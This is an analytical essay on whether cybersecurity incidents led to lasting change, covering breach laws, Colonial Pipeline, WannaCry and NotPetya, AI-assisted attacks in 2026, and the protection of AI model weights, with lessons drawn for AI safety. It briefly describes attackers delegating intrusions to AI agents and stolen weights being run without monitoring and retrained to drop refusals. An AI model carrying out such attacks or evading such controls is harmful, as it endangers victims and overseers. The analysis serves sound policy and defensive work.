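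Serious flaws became rarer in Microsoft's next server product, Windows Server 2003. Microsoft counted 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server and nine in the same period for its successor, a fall of 78 per cent. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a smaller fall, from 62 bulletins to 24. These are Microsoft's own counts, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) calls it "premature" to draw firm conclusions.

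Microsoft made the change last by making the security work from the halt a routine part of development. By 2005 it was making this process mandatory for software that would handle personal data, connect to a network or run in an organisation. Engineers had to take security training every year, and a separate team had to review each product before release.

None of this protected the software people already had. MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the safer versions would take several years to make up even half of the servers in use. Slammer and Blaster both struck in 2003, and the flaw that Blaster exploited was also present in Windows Server 2003, so the reviewers had missed it.

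### Breach notification laws

California's legislature was already considering a breach notification bill in 2002 when intruders got into a state data centre that held information on state employees, including legislators. The centre's managers waited two months to tell them. The bill then passed quickly, by 78 votes to none (Murciano-Goroff, 2019, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*). From July 2003, businesses had to tell Californian customers if an intruder obtained their unencrypted personal data. No other state had such a law in force until 2005, the year of the ChoicePoint breach. By 2018, all fifty had one (Kesari, 2023, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*).

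Breach disclosure laws might reduce harm in two ways. Customers who learn of a breach can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit records, and companies may improve their security to avoid sending notification letters. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) looked for the combined effect in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had one with changes in states that did not yet. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent in an earlier draft.

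Breaches caused at most 35 per cent of the identity thefts with a known source, so a 6.1 per cent cut in breach-related thefts would reduce all identity theft by about 2 per cent. The complaints are also an imperfect measure of identity theft, because many victims never complain and a notification letter may prompt others to.

Murciano-Goroff measured the age of companies' web server software, which companies control directly. Servers usually send their software version along with a web page, and the Internet Archive has saved this information for years. He collected it for 213,810 American companies. To isolate the effect of California's law, he took about 15,000 companies with mainly local customers, such as restaurants and clinics, and compared those based in California with those elsewhere. The law led Californian companies to run software about ten days newer than they otherwise would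 have, when the average age was more than nineteen months. His estimates of the reduction in age range from 1.7 to 2.7 per cent overall, and from 6.6 to 7.9 per cent for companies with more than 250 employees.

Murciano-Goroff also found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicly known hack. Based on that relationship, software 2.7 per cent newer would reduce the odds of a hack by less than half of one per cent. Some companies outside California may also have responded to the law, which would make the true effect larger than estimated, but it would have to be many times larger to matter much.

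Murciano-Goroff's data also show a bigger change, unrelated to the law. In July 2002, many companies inside and outside California updated at once after the unexpected announcement of a flaw in Apache, the most common web server. Murciano-Goroff had to leave out the months before that jump so that it would not hide the effect he was looking for. Companies responded more to news of a specific flaw with a free fix than to the law, which gave them a general reason to be careful.

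Later studies disagree about whether the laws prevent breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) reports no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no later fall in the misuse of data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant fall in breaches, and finds that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. Breach counts are a poor test for both studies, because a new law forces companies to report breaches they would once have kept quiet. The recorded number can therefore rise even if the real number falls.

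The threat to a careless company is also weaker than legislators assumed. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no loss of revenue at a retailer that disclosed a breach. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) points out that victims who sue may struggle to prove they lost money. Overall, the evidence supports a small benefit from the laws, probably greater at large companies.

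### Pipeline rules after the Colonial attack

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers. The attackers had logged in through an old remote-access account that required only a password, which had leaked. Colonial shut the pipeline for five days, drivers emptied filling stations across the south-east, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

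The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines. GAO reported in 2018 that the TSA's pipeline security branch had at one point shrunk to a single employee. Twenty days after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the TSA ordered the owners of critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and check their defences against the guidelines within 30 days. A second order in July required specific protections, including separating the computers that run a pipeline from office computers.

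This is the clearest of the four cases in which an incident caused the change, because the TSA had left the same power unused for nearly twenty years. It could act within weeks only because Congress had already given it that power, including the right to issue urgent orders without public consultation. Operators complained that some of the hastily written requirements did not suit industrial equipment. In 2022 the TSA rewrote the July order to let companies choose how to reach the required results, and in November 2024 it proposed permanent rules.

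There is no good public measure of whether pipelines now suffer fewer break-ins. The orders changed what companies had to do, but successful attacks on pipelines were already rare before 2021, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that the orders made pipelines safer.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing. It encrypted the files on more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, almost two months earlier.

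England's National Health Service was among the worst affected by the WannaCry attack in May 2017. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, and staff had to cancel thousands of appointments. NHS Digital, which provided the health service's national computer services, had sent alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the patch. But it could not order them to do so, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. CERT/CC also had no power to order anyone to act on its warnings when it started in 1988.

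NotPetya followed on 27 June, 46 days after WannaCry. It reached its first victims through an update to MeDoc, a Ukrainian tax program. It then used the same Windows flaw and also collected passwords from each infected machine, which let it spread to patched computers. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Fiebig, 2019) describes how it spread from Maersk's Kyiv office through the whole shipping company, which lost $200 million to $300 million in revenue. Maersk rebuilt its central login system from a copy at one office that a power cut had taken offline.

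Fiebig accepts that Maersk could hardly have stopped the malicious update, but argues that the company could have confined the damage to Ukraine by dividing its network into separate sections, a precaution specialists had recommended since the Morris worm. This would have limited malware spreading through stolen passwords as well as through the unpatched flaw, so patching alone is too simple a lesson to draw from NotPetya.

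The two attacks had some effect. The British government promised the health service £150 million for security over three years, and Fiebig assumes that Maersk now takes security seriously. But in February 2018, nine months after WannaCry, NHS Digital told Parliament that all 200 trusts it had assessed had failed the recommended security standard. It added that the standard was demanding, so some of the failures may have been narrow. The European Union's first security rules for essential services took effect in May 2018, but governments had agreed on them in 2016, before either attack. Neither incident produced a general duty to install patches.

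The Colonial Pipeline attack changed practice more than NotPetya did, even though it caused less damage. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, with damage in the billions of dollars, while the Colonial shutdown lasted less than a week. Drivers queuing for petrol may have put more pressure on American politicians than losses at shipping and drug companies did. Pipelines also had an obvious regulator, whereas NotPetya's victims were in many industries and countries.

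### The comparison with aviation

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that learns from its failures. Fiebig dates the change to the two decades after 1945. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York in circumstances similar to those of a collision four years earlier. The Federal Aviation Administration then publicly analysed the causes and required the precautions that would have prevented the crash. By 1989, he writes, two planes passing two miles apart could lead to the same level of investigation as the 1960 collision.

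In the United States, one agency investigates airline accidents and recommends changes, and another decides whether to require them. The second agency can enforce its rules because it can stop an airline from landing. Passengers also have an obvious interest in safe flights, while the people whose data a company loses are often not its customers, as with Equifax. The closest equivalent in computing, the Cyber Safety Review Board, could neither compel evidence nor make rules. Fiebig proposes public investigations of major security failures, with small fines that double each time an organisation breaks the resulting rules.

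Many security specialists dislike the comparison with aviation. *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* quotes Dug Song, the founder of the security company Duo, who said that planes crash the same way only once or twice while organisations are breached the same way over and over. The essay shares his frustration but rejects the analogy. One good reason to reject it is that most air accidents have no attacker, whereas a burglar or a spy looks for another weak spot when one is strengthened. Aviation has the same problem with deliberate attacks. After airlines locked cockpit doors in response to the hijackings of September 2001, terrorists tried explosives in shoes and then in drinks bottles.

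The objection is strongest for attackers who can find new flaws, and Fiebig himself treats such attacks as mostly unpreventable. The objection is much weaker for WannaCry, which used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and for the Colonial attack, which used an old password. Rules against known mistakes would at least make attackers work harder, but they might still prevent fewer losses than aviation rules do, since some attackers would switch to another method.

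### Warnings, publicity and fatigue

People have warned of a much worse attack for as long as there have been incidents. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told Congress to expect an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In October 2012 Leon Panetta, the Defense Secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life, and urged Congress to pass a bill on the security of critical infrastructure. The bill had stalled in the Senate that August, when it got 52 of the 60 votes it needed. In a second vote in November, a month after the speech, it got 51.

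One vote is not enough evidence that such warnings are useless, since business groups opposed the bill and senators had already taken sides. The comparison with Pearl Harbor may even have helped military budgets. But it also makes a theft of records or a closed hospital look minor next to a surprise attack that kills thousands.

Fatigue is a common and plausible explanation for weak public reactions, but there is little direct evidence for it. Romanosky and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fred Cate, who argued in 2005 that people who receive too many breach notices may stop paying attention. If fatigue were the main problem, notification laws should have worked well at first and then become less effective. The 2023 study found no effect on breaches in any period it examined, which is consistent with a public that never reacted much. Few people can judge what a notice means for them or do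 much about it.

Publicity does get particular flaws fixed. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, made headlines in April 2014, and *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) notes that only 3 per cent of the million most popular websites were still vulnerable two months later. Getting the remaining owners to act may take a more personal approach. In a randomised trial described in the same paper, with 1,359 operators of German websites that were leaking information, letters worked better than emails. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), researchers contacted 4,594 owners of sites with a setting that broke legal requirements. Describing the fault as a legal problem had a large effect on whether owners fixed it. The researchers deliberately chose a fault that owners had no reason to leave alone, so the effect might be smaller for a patch that could break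 an old program.

### The low status of patching in the US military

Attention can also go to the wrong kind of work. In June 1997 about 25 specialists from the National Security Agency attacked American military networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The organisers had planned for two weeks but stopped after four days because the attackers had got into so many systems, including those of the command responsible for the Pacific. Some staff had given out their passwords over the telephone, and others had left well-known flaws unpatched.

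The exercise exposed failures of both prevention and response, and the Defense Department reacted by creating a task force that concentrated on response. Of its 19 planned posts, ten were for operations, five for intelligence and four for communications. Its head of operations told an interviewer in 1999, "We don't fix computers." Technical agencies had wanted the task force to search for vulnerabilities as well, but Jay Healey, an Air Force intelligence officer, recorded in October 1998 that the armed services had "strongly resisted" giving it preventive work.

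The services had evidence that prevention mattered. A 1999 Air Force analysis examined the previous year's intrusions in which attackers had gained full control of a machine, and found that most resulted from staff ignoring security policies or published warnings. The analysts judged only 13 per cent of these intrusions to be definitely unpreventable.

The difference in status arose because military careers reward fighting, and tracking an intruder looks more like fighting than installing updates does. Officers who wanted commanders to take computer security seriously therefore presented it as a form of combat. This worked mainly for colleagues who attacked or pursued enemies. When the Army created a cyber branch in 2014 as a peer of the infantry and artillery, its members conducted attacks and responded to intrusions, while the specialists who protected networks day to day stayed in support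 roles.

In 2008, the National Security Agency devised a fix within a day of finding malicious software on classified networks, but the Defense Department needed well over a year to install it everywhere. The government responded to the intrusion by creating Cyber Command. In 2015, senior officials ordered a campaign to improve basic precautions. GAO found in 2020 that seven of the 11 tasks in one part of the campaign were still incomplete, four years after their deadlines.

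These events involved one unusually hierarchical employer, and civilian companies may reward maintenance better. Still, they show that an incident can increase spending on security and raise its status while doing little to fix the weaknesses that let the attackers in.

### Conditions that separate the cases

The cases of change had more in common with one another than the incidents behind them did.

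| Case | What existed beforehand | Who could insist | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 purchasing rule | Published criteria and a testing programme | Federal buyers | 1992 |
| Microsoft's halt | A security team and a trial on .NET | Senior executives | Two months for Windows |
| California's notification law | A bill before the legislature | Courts, through customers' lawsuits | Prompt notice after a breach |
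| Pipeline rules | Legal power over pipelines since 2001 | TSA | 12 hours to report, 30 days for a review |
| WannaCry and NotPetya | A free patch | Nobody with authority over most victims | None |

Practice changed when someone could require the work, set a date and check the result. The victims of WannaCry had a ready remedy but no one with that authority over them, so having a remedy does not explain the difference. An incident was not necessary either, since the purchasing rule came without one. The 30-day sprint after the federal personnel breach also fits this pattern, because the White House could give agencies orders and compare their progress. The authority also has to last, and the government-wide rule on software vendors' attestations that followed SolarWinds did not.

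Prior plans seem to help because attention fades soon after an attack. Microsoft, California and the TSA could all act within months because somebody had already done part of the work. But plans are common and most are never carried out, such as the one for an Information Security Foundation in the 1990s. When a plan is followed by success, it seems more important in hindsight than it would have at the time.

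Authority is a better explanation of whether people acted than of whether their action helped. California's law had strong legal force but probably a small effect, because a company could comply by sending letters without changing its servers. Microsoft's managers required the preventive work itself, and the company had the largest measured improvement of these cases, though by its own count.

The comparison has only four cases of change, and WannaCry and NotPetya are nearly a single case because they exploited the same flaw and struck within seven weeks of each other. The cases are all famous, so the comparison leaves out little-noticed improvements and forgotten failures. The conditions in the table also come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. A fairer test would take a long list of incidents, record who had authority and what plans existed before each one, and only then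 look at what changed.

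## Attacks by people using AI and the security of AI developers

Many organisations that leave known weaknesses in place come to no harm because nobody bothers to attack them. Once attacks take little effort, these organisations lose that protection, and weaknesses that have accumulated over many years all become more dangerous at once.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* (about 2024) called this situation a "cyberattack overhang" and argued that infrastructure kept running mainly because potential attackers held back. Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* describes neglected systems as "secure by apathy". Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument, which concerns what it calls "trailing-edge organizations".

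### The trailing-edge argument

A trailing-edge organisation runs old software, has few security staff and is slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone contrast it with companies such as Google, which expect attacks by foreign governments and spend accordingly. They think most firms are closer to the trailing edge, and cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Forty per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32 per cent figure probably understates how many firms update promptly, since a small business whose computers update themselves may never have written a policy.

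Large firms can also be among the slowest to secure their systems. Years before its breach, Equifax audited its own patching and found eight deficiencies, including the lack of an accurate list of its systems. It set deadlines for fixing them and missed several.

Murphy and Stone's explanation for how such firms escaped harm starts with the attacker's costs. Suppose an attempted break-in at a small firm succeeds one time in ten and a success earns the attacker $20,000, so each attempt is worth $2,000 on average. An attacker who needs $5,000 of skilled labour per attempt will choose other targets. If software can do the same work for $50, attacking the firm becomes profitable, and so does attacking one where the expected return is only $100.

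Until recently, people had to do most of the steps in an attack themselves. Few had the skills, and many who did could earn a good living legally. Some also feared being caught, because investigators can often identify attackers from their habits and the tools they reuse. AI weakens all of these restraints. It can do much of the work, guide beginners through the rest and write new tools for each attack, which leaves investigators less to compare. It also shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. A firm that takes two months to install a patch therefore runs a greater risk than before, and catching up with today's best practice may not be enough.

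The Gordon–Loeb formula shows why neglect could once have been sensible. Suppose a firm would lose $1 million in a breach and its defences would fail against 60 per cent of attacks. If the chance that anyone attacks it in a year is 5 per cent, its potential loss L is $50,000 and, with the same α as in the earlier example, it should spend nothing extra on security. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, L is $500,000 and it should spend about $73,000. Extra spending becomes worthwhile once the chance of attack passes about 17 per cent, so a policy of spending nothing extra could go from right to badly wrong within months.

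Such a firm cannot correct its mistake at once, because replacing old systems can take years. Murphy and Stone add that it may be unable to hire security workers, who are already scarce. The pay statistics give little support for a general shortage before 2026. But a surge of attacks could create one, because thousands of firms would compete for people who take years to train.

### What happened in autumn 2026

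On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes its officials as saying that attackers could now work more quickly and persistently "at low cost". They were combining attack software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The security company CrowdStrike told a conference that it was tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

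This is close to what Murphy and Stone predicted, since the NCSC found a change in cost and speed but no new weaknesses. The centre gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the rise was. Its judgement that good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks applies only to those it saw. The journalist Alexander Martin reports that the current tools are "noisy", meaning that they generate a lot of suspicious traffic and are easy to detect. Any quieter attacks are less likely to be in the centre's sample and may be harder to prevent.

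Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual review had noted a surge in newly discovered flaws, but Martin wrote that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if attackers were still mainly using old weaknesses, as the November post indicates.

Japan has published the best figures. Companies there must report personal data leaks within three to five days of discovering them. The table uses the monthly counts of reports involving unauthorised access from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

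| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. A rise that steep is very unlikely to be chance, but it may exaggerate the increase in attacks. A company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same incident. One attack on a shared service can also produce many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on a single provider, Plaid, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. However, the count leaves out most financial and telecommunications firms, which report to other regulators.

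The regulator did not record how many of the attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many are "thought" to have involved it. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the widely quoted total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, includes some people several times. The government has promised emergency countermeasures.

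The Japanese figures also allow a rough test of the claim that AI exposes firms once too unimportant to attack. If it does, small breaches should make up a growing share of the total, but their share hardly changed. Among reports that gave the number of people affected, 94 per cent involved 100,000 people or fewer in April, and 93 per cent did in the first half of October. The test is rough because 100,000 customers is a lot for a small firm and a quarter of the October reports gave no number. But the companies that reported possible leaks in late October included well-known ones, such as Sony Life Insurance and All Nippon Airways.

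A private survey by MM Research Institute suggests that attackers have been targeting places that hold many companies' data. Breaches at providers of online business services stayed below ten a month until the summer, then reached 52 in November, more than a fifth of the 237 breaches the survey found. A small firm that no attacker has heard of can therefore become a victim through a supplier, and improving its own security would do little to prevent this.

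The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes attackers using AI at several stages of an intrusion, from studying the target to copying out its data, but gives no figures. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order requires it, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Some attackers had left the name of their tool, ARTEX, in the traffic they sent. They were either careless or saw no need to hide, which fits the prediction that AI would bring in less skilled people.

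The evidence supports the claim that attacks became cheaper and more frequent. We still don't know whether the extra attacks fell mainly on organisations with neglected security, because nobody has published a comparison of the victims' earlier security with that of similar firms that escaped.

### Ciaran Martin's equilibrium

A rise in ordinary attacks is not the disaster that officials have predicted since the 1990s. Ciaran Martin, who led the NCSC from its creation in 2016 until 2020, tries to explain why that disaster has not happened. In *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, a Blavatnik School of Government paper written before the attacks of autumn 2026, he attributes the "uneasy peace" to a balance with three components.

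The first is that societies do not entrust human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but aircraft already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Hospitals are the main exception. A University of Minnesota study estimated that ransomware attacks led to the deaths of 42 to 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Ciaran Martin thinks this part of the balance can survive AI, because people choose how much control to give machines. He cites the slow, heavily tested introduction of driverless cars as an encouraging sign.

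The second component of the balance is that only a few organisations can carry out the most destructive attacks. The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme discovered in 2010 took years of preparation, skilled people and some luck. Governments with that ability also have reason to hold back, because their victims can retaliate. Ciaran Martin considers this the weakest part of the balance under AI, which makes attacks cheaper and easier. Terrorist groups have long wanted this ability, and he doubts that they would hold back as governments do.

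Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Both sides scan the internet for unpatched machines, for example, and the outcome depends on who scans better and whether the machines' owners act on warnings. He expects this component to hold as long as governments keep their own specialists and the security industry keeps up.

The autumn attacks do not clearly break any of the three components. The NCSC described effects ranging from outages to compromised systems, and it judged that the tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. The attacks made wider use of ordinary methods, whereas the second component concerns exceptional ones. However, there are signs of change in that component too. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published a week later, says that progress in the most advanced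 models changes the calculation of risk "for all organisations".

Ciaran Martin's theory and the trailing-edge argument can both be right, because they concern different kinds of harm. A country could avoid catastrophe and still suffer thousands more thefts and shutdowns each year, with careless firms among the victims.

### AI as a substitute for scarce defenders

The more hopeful view is that AI supplies the skill that defenders have lacked. In 2014 RAND found that the scarcest workers were those who could find hidden intruders and unknown flaws. Software can now do some of that work. Major technology companies are fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the project that maintains Linux, a free operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to the head of the NCSC. The British government tried AI on its own networks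 in a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS, but officials extended it to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities".

In theory, this should eventually favour defenders. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that extra effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, because any fixed program has a limited number of flaws. Suppose an attacker finds ten flaws at random and needs only one that the defender has missed. If the defender has fixed half the flaws, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. The attacker's chance of success is still about 65 per cent when 90 per cent are fixed, but falls to about 10 per cent when 99 per cent are fixed. Defenders therefore gain most from fixing the last tenth of the flaws, which requires thorough searching that human experts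 were too few and too expensive to do.

Real programs keep changing, and each change can introduce new flaws. Defenders may benefit here too, because they can use AI to check new code before anyone uses it, while attackers see the code only afterwards, if at all.

Delays in finding and fixing flaws seldom held up trailing-edge organisations. Google's vulnerability research team reports that, of the flaws it found, vendors fixed 96.9 per cent within its deadline, normally 90 days. WannaCry's victims had a patch available for two months and did not install it. If AI multiplies the number of patches, such organisations will have more to install and will fall further behind.

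The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, therefore told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. Hurried patching can also break systems, so managers who delay updates sometimes have good reason. In November, widespread outages hit American organisations, including the Department of Agriculture and the National Security Agency. Skinner notes that officials blamed technical problems for most of them, and Johnson writes that patching flaws found by AI appears to have been part of the cause.

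AI might eventually help companies install patches too. It can watch a company's network and keep an up-to-date list of every program on it, which Equifax needed in 2017. But every company has a different mix of systems, so somebody has to adapt the tool for each company. Patching is easier for firms that rent their software online, because the supplier installs the patches for all its customers at once. The drawback is that a failure at the supplier also reaches all of them at once, as happened in the attacks on Japanese service providers.

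The British government is paying for some of this work. It has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organisations. These programmes could reach organisations that would never have hired a specialist, but they are too new to have results. The United States is attempting its own response through CISA, an agency that has lost about a third of its staff.

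The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control the systems under attack and can change them. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, also expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears away the undergrowth. All three views allow for defenders to be better off eventually, but some organisations could go bankrupt before then.

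### What an attacker could steal from an AI developer

AI companies make some of the tools that attackers use, and they are also targets. Their most distinctive asset is a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. Training a leading model is very expensive, but its weights are stored as a large file that can be copied. Someone who copied it could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

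An intruder might also try to steal training methods, unreleased research or customers' conversations, or secretly alter a model that other people rely on. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company told its staff but not the public, which learned of the breach from the *New York Times* more than a year later. Insiders are a danger too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China.

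In 2024, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a detailed study of the problem. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Assumed budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
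| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and paying outsiders to test the defences. In 2024 it thought that developers could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from governments to do so.

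Because the levels depend on what attackers can do, a company's level can fall even if its defences stay the same. If AI lets a criminal do for $10,000 what used to cost $1 million, defences that once met level 3 may meet only level 2. AI developers face the same problem as trailing-edge organisations, though they start from a much stronger position.

### What developers disclose

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which the AI company Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weight files are large, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take about nine days to copy at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic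 aimed these controls at criminals and other non-state groups, and did not claim that they would stop the most capable governments or sophisticated insiders.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. It recommends level 4 only for models that could automate much of AI research. Both documents are companies' accounts of their own plans or practice, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test. They still include more than software vendors disclosed in the 1990s.

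Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. They may redact details that would help an attacker. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a company whose best model was stolen by a foreign government might have no duty under this law to report it.

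European rules are stricter on this point. EU law requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law also agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

### Whether AI developers have better incentives

Software vendors neglected security partly because their customers suffered the losses from attacks. If someone steals an AI model's weights, the developer itself suffers a loss, because a rival that obtained them could sell the same service without paying for the training. AI developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to guard their weights than Microsoft had to remove flaws from Windows in the 1990s.

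AI developers' commercial incentive to protect their model weights has limits. Weights lose commercial value quickly as better models appear, but a criminal or a hostile state could keep using a stolen model for years. The developer would lose sales, while other people would bear most of the later harm, the same externality that leads other firms to spend too little on security. AI developers are also under at least as much pressure to release products before competitors as earlier software companies were, and strict security slows down researchers who need to work with the weights every day.

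The benefit of one developer's security also depends on the security of others. A thief who wants a powerful model needs only one, and will presumably try the company with the weakest defences. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if others do not take them. A developer that reached level 4 alone would protect its own business, but the thief could steal a similar model from a competitor. Several companies also publish their weights for anyone to download, so they have no secret copy to protect.

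The autumn attackers did not need to steal weights, since they could use free models or buy illegal access to commercial ones. Developers have less at stake in preventing such misuse, because the victims are usually strangers. Manheim complains that the companies able to solve the problem are not responsible for doing so. That may be starting to change in Britain, where the government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Such a rule would give vendors a reason to fix their own software, but it might not cover an AI company whose model helped someone break into that software.

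## What the cybersecurity record can and cannot predict about AI safety effort

People who fear that the world will do too little about AI safety often cite cybersecurity as a precedent. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cybersecurity has had many salient incidents.
2. Those incidents did not bring adequate effort.
3. AI shares the features that explain why they did not.
4. AI incidents alone will therefore not bring adequate effort on AI safety.

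Nobody disputes the number of incidents. Security spending and staff have grown by 8 to 10 per cent a year for at least a decade, so the claim that effort stayed inadequate needs qualifying. That record gives no reason to expect AI safety effort to stagnate. But well-known weaknesses lasted for decades, and the economic models give good reason to think that firms spend less on security than would be best for society, though nobody has measured the shortfall.

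The cybersecurity record supports the view that incidents alone are not enough to increase effort, but not the stronger claim that they make no difference. A few incidents did change practice, usually where somebody could require particular work and check that it was done. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether AI resembles cybersecurity in the ways that matter.

### The California report and the closing window

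In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice on regulating "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), uses the Morris worm to make a point about timing.

Bommasani and colleagues write that the internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers had already warned about computer security, and a 1976 article described 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000. The Morris worm then exposed the danger to everyone. Officials dealt with the incident but did not reform the system, and left the rest to the courts. Once the internet had passed from DARPA to commercial providers, many more parties had a say in any change, and the old weaknesses were effectively locked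 in. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to govern AI easily may not last either.

Their estimate of what the delay cost is inconsistent. They put the damage to the United States at "millions of dollars annually", but then put losses to consumers at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be about $260 billion to $1.2 trillion at 2024 levels. Neither figure separates the losses that a safer early design would have prevented from those that would have happened anyway.

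### Could anyone have secured the early internet?

The lesson about a missed window assumes that securing the early internet was feasible at a reasonable cost, but the California report does not examine that assumption.

Vendors repaired the particular faults that the 1988 Morris worm had used, but other programs still failed to check the length of their input, because Unix programmers worked in C, which makes this mistake easy. Safer languages existed. In 1987 the Defense Department made one of them, Ada, its standard for new software, but it granted many exceptions and dropped the rule ten years later, by which time most of the industry was using other languages. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI safety with cybersecurity, attributes about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities to errors in handling memory, such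 as failing to check input length. That figure fits products written in C and its relatives, such as Windows, better than software in general, but the choice of C in the 1970s was still causing vulnerabilities half a century later.

Changing the network was easier while it was small. On 1 January 1983, the Defense Department made the few hundred computers on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, switch to the communication rules that the internet still uses. By 1988, a similar order would have had to cover about 60,000 machines, many of them outside the department's control. When engineers designed a new addressing system for the internet in the 1990s, nobody could order anyone to adopt it, and about 30 years later only about half of Google's users have it. The opportunity to make a change can therefore pass, at least when everyone has to make the change together.

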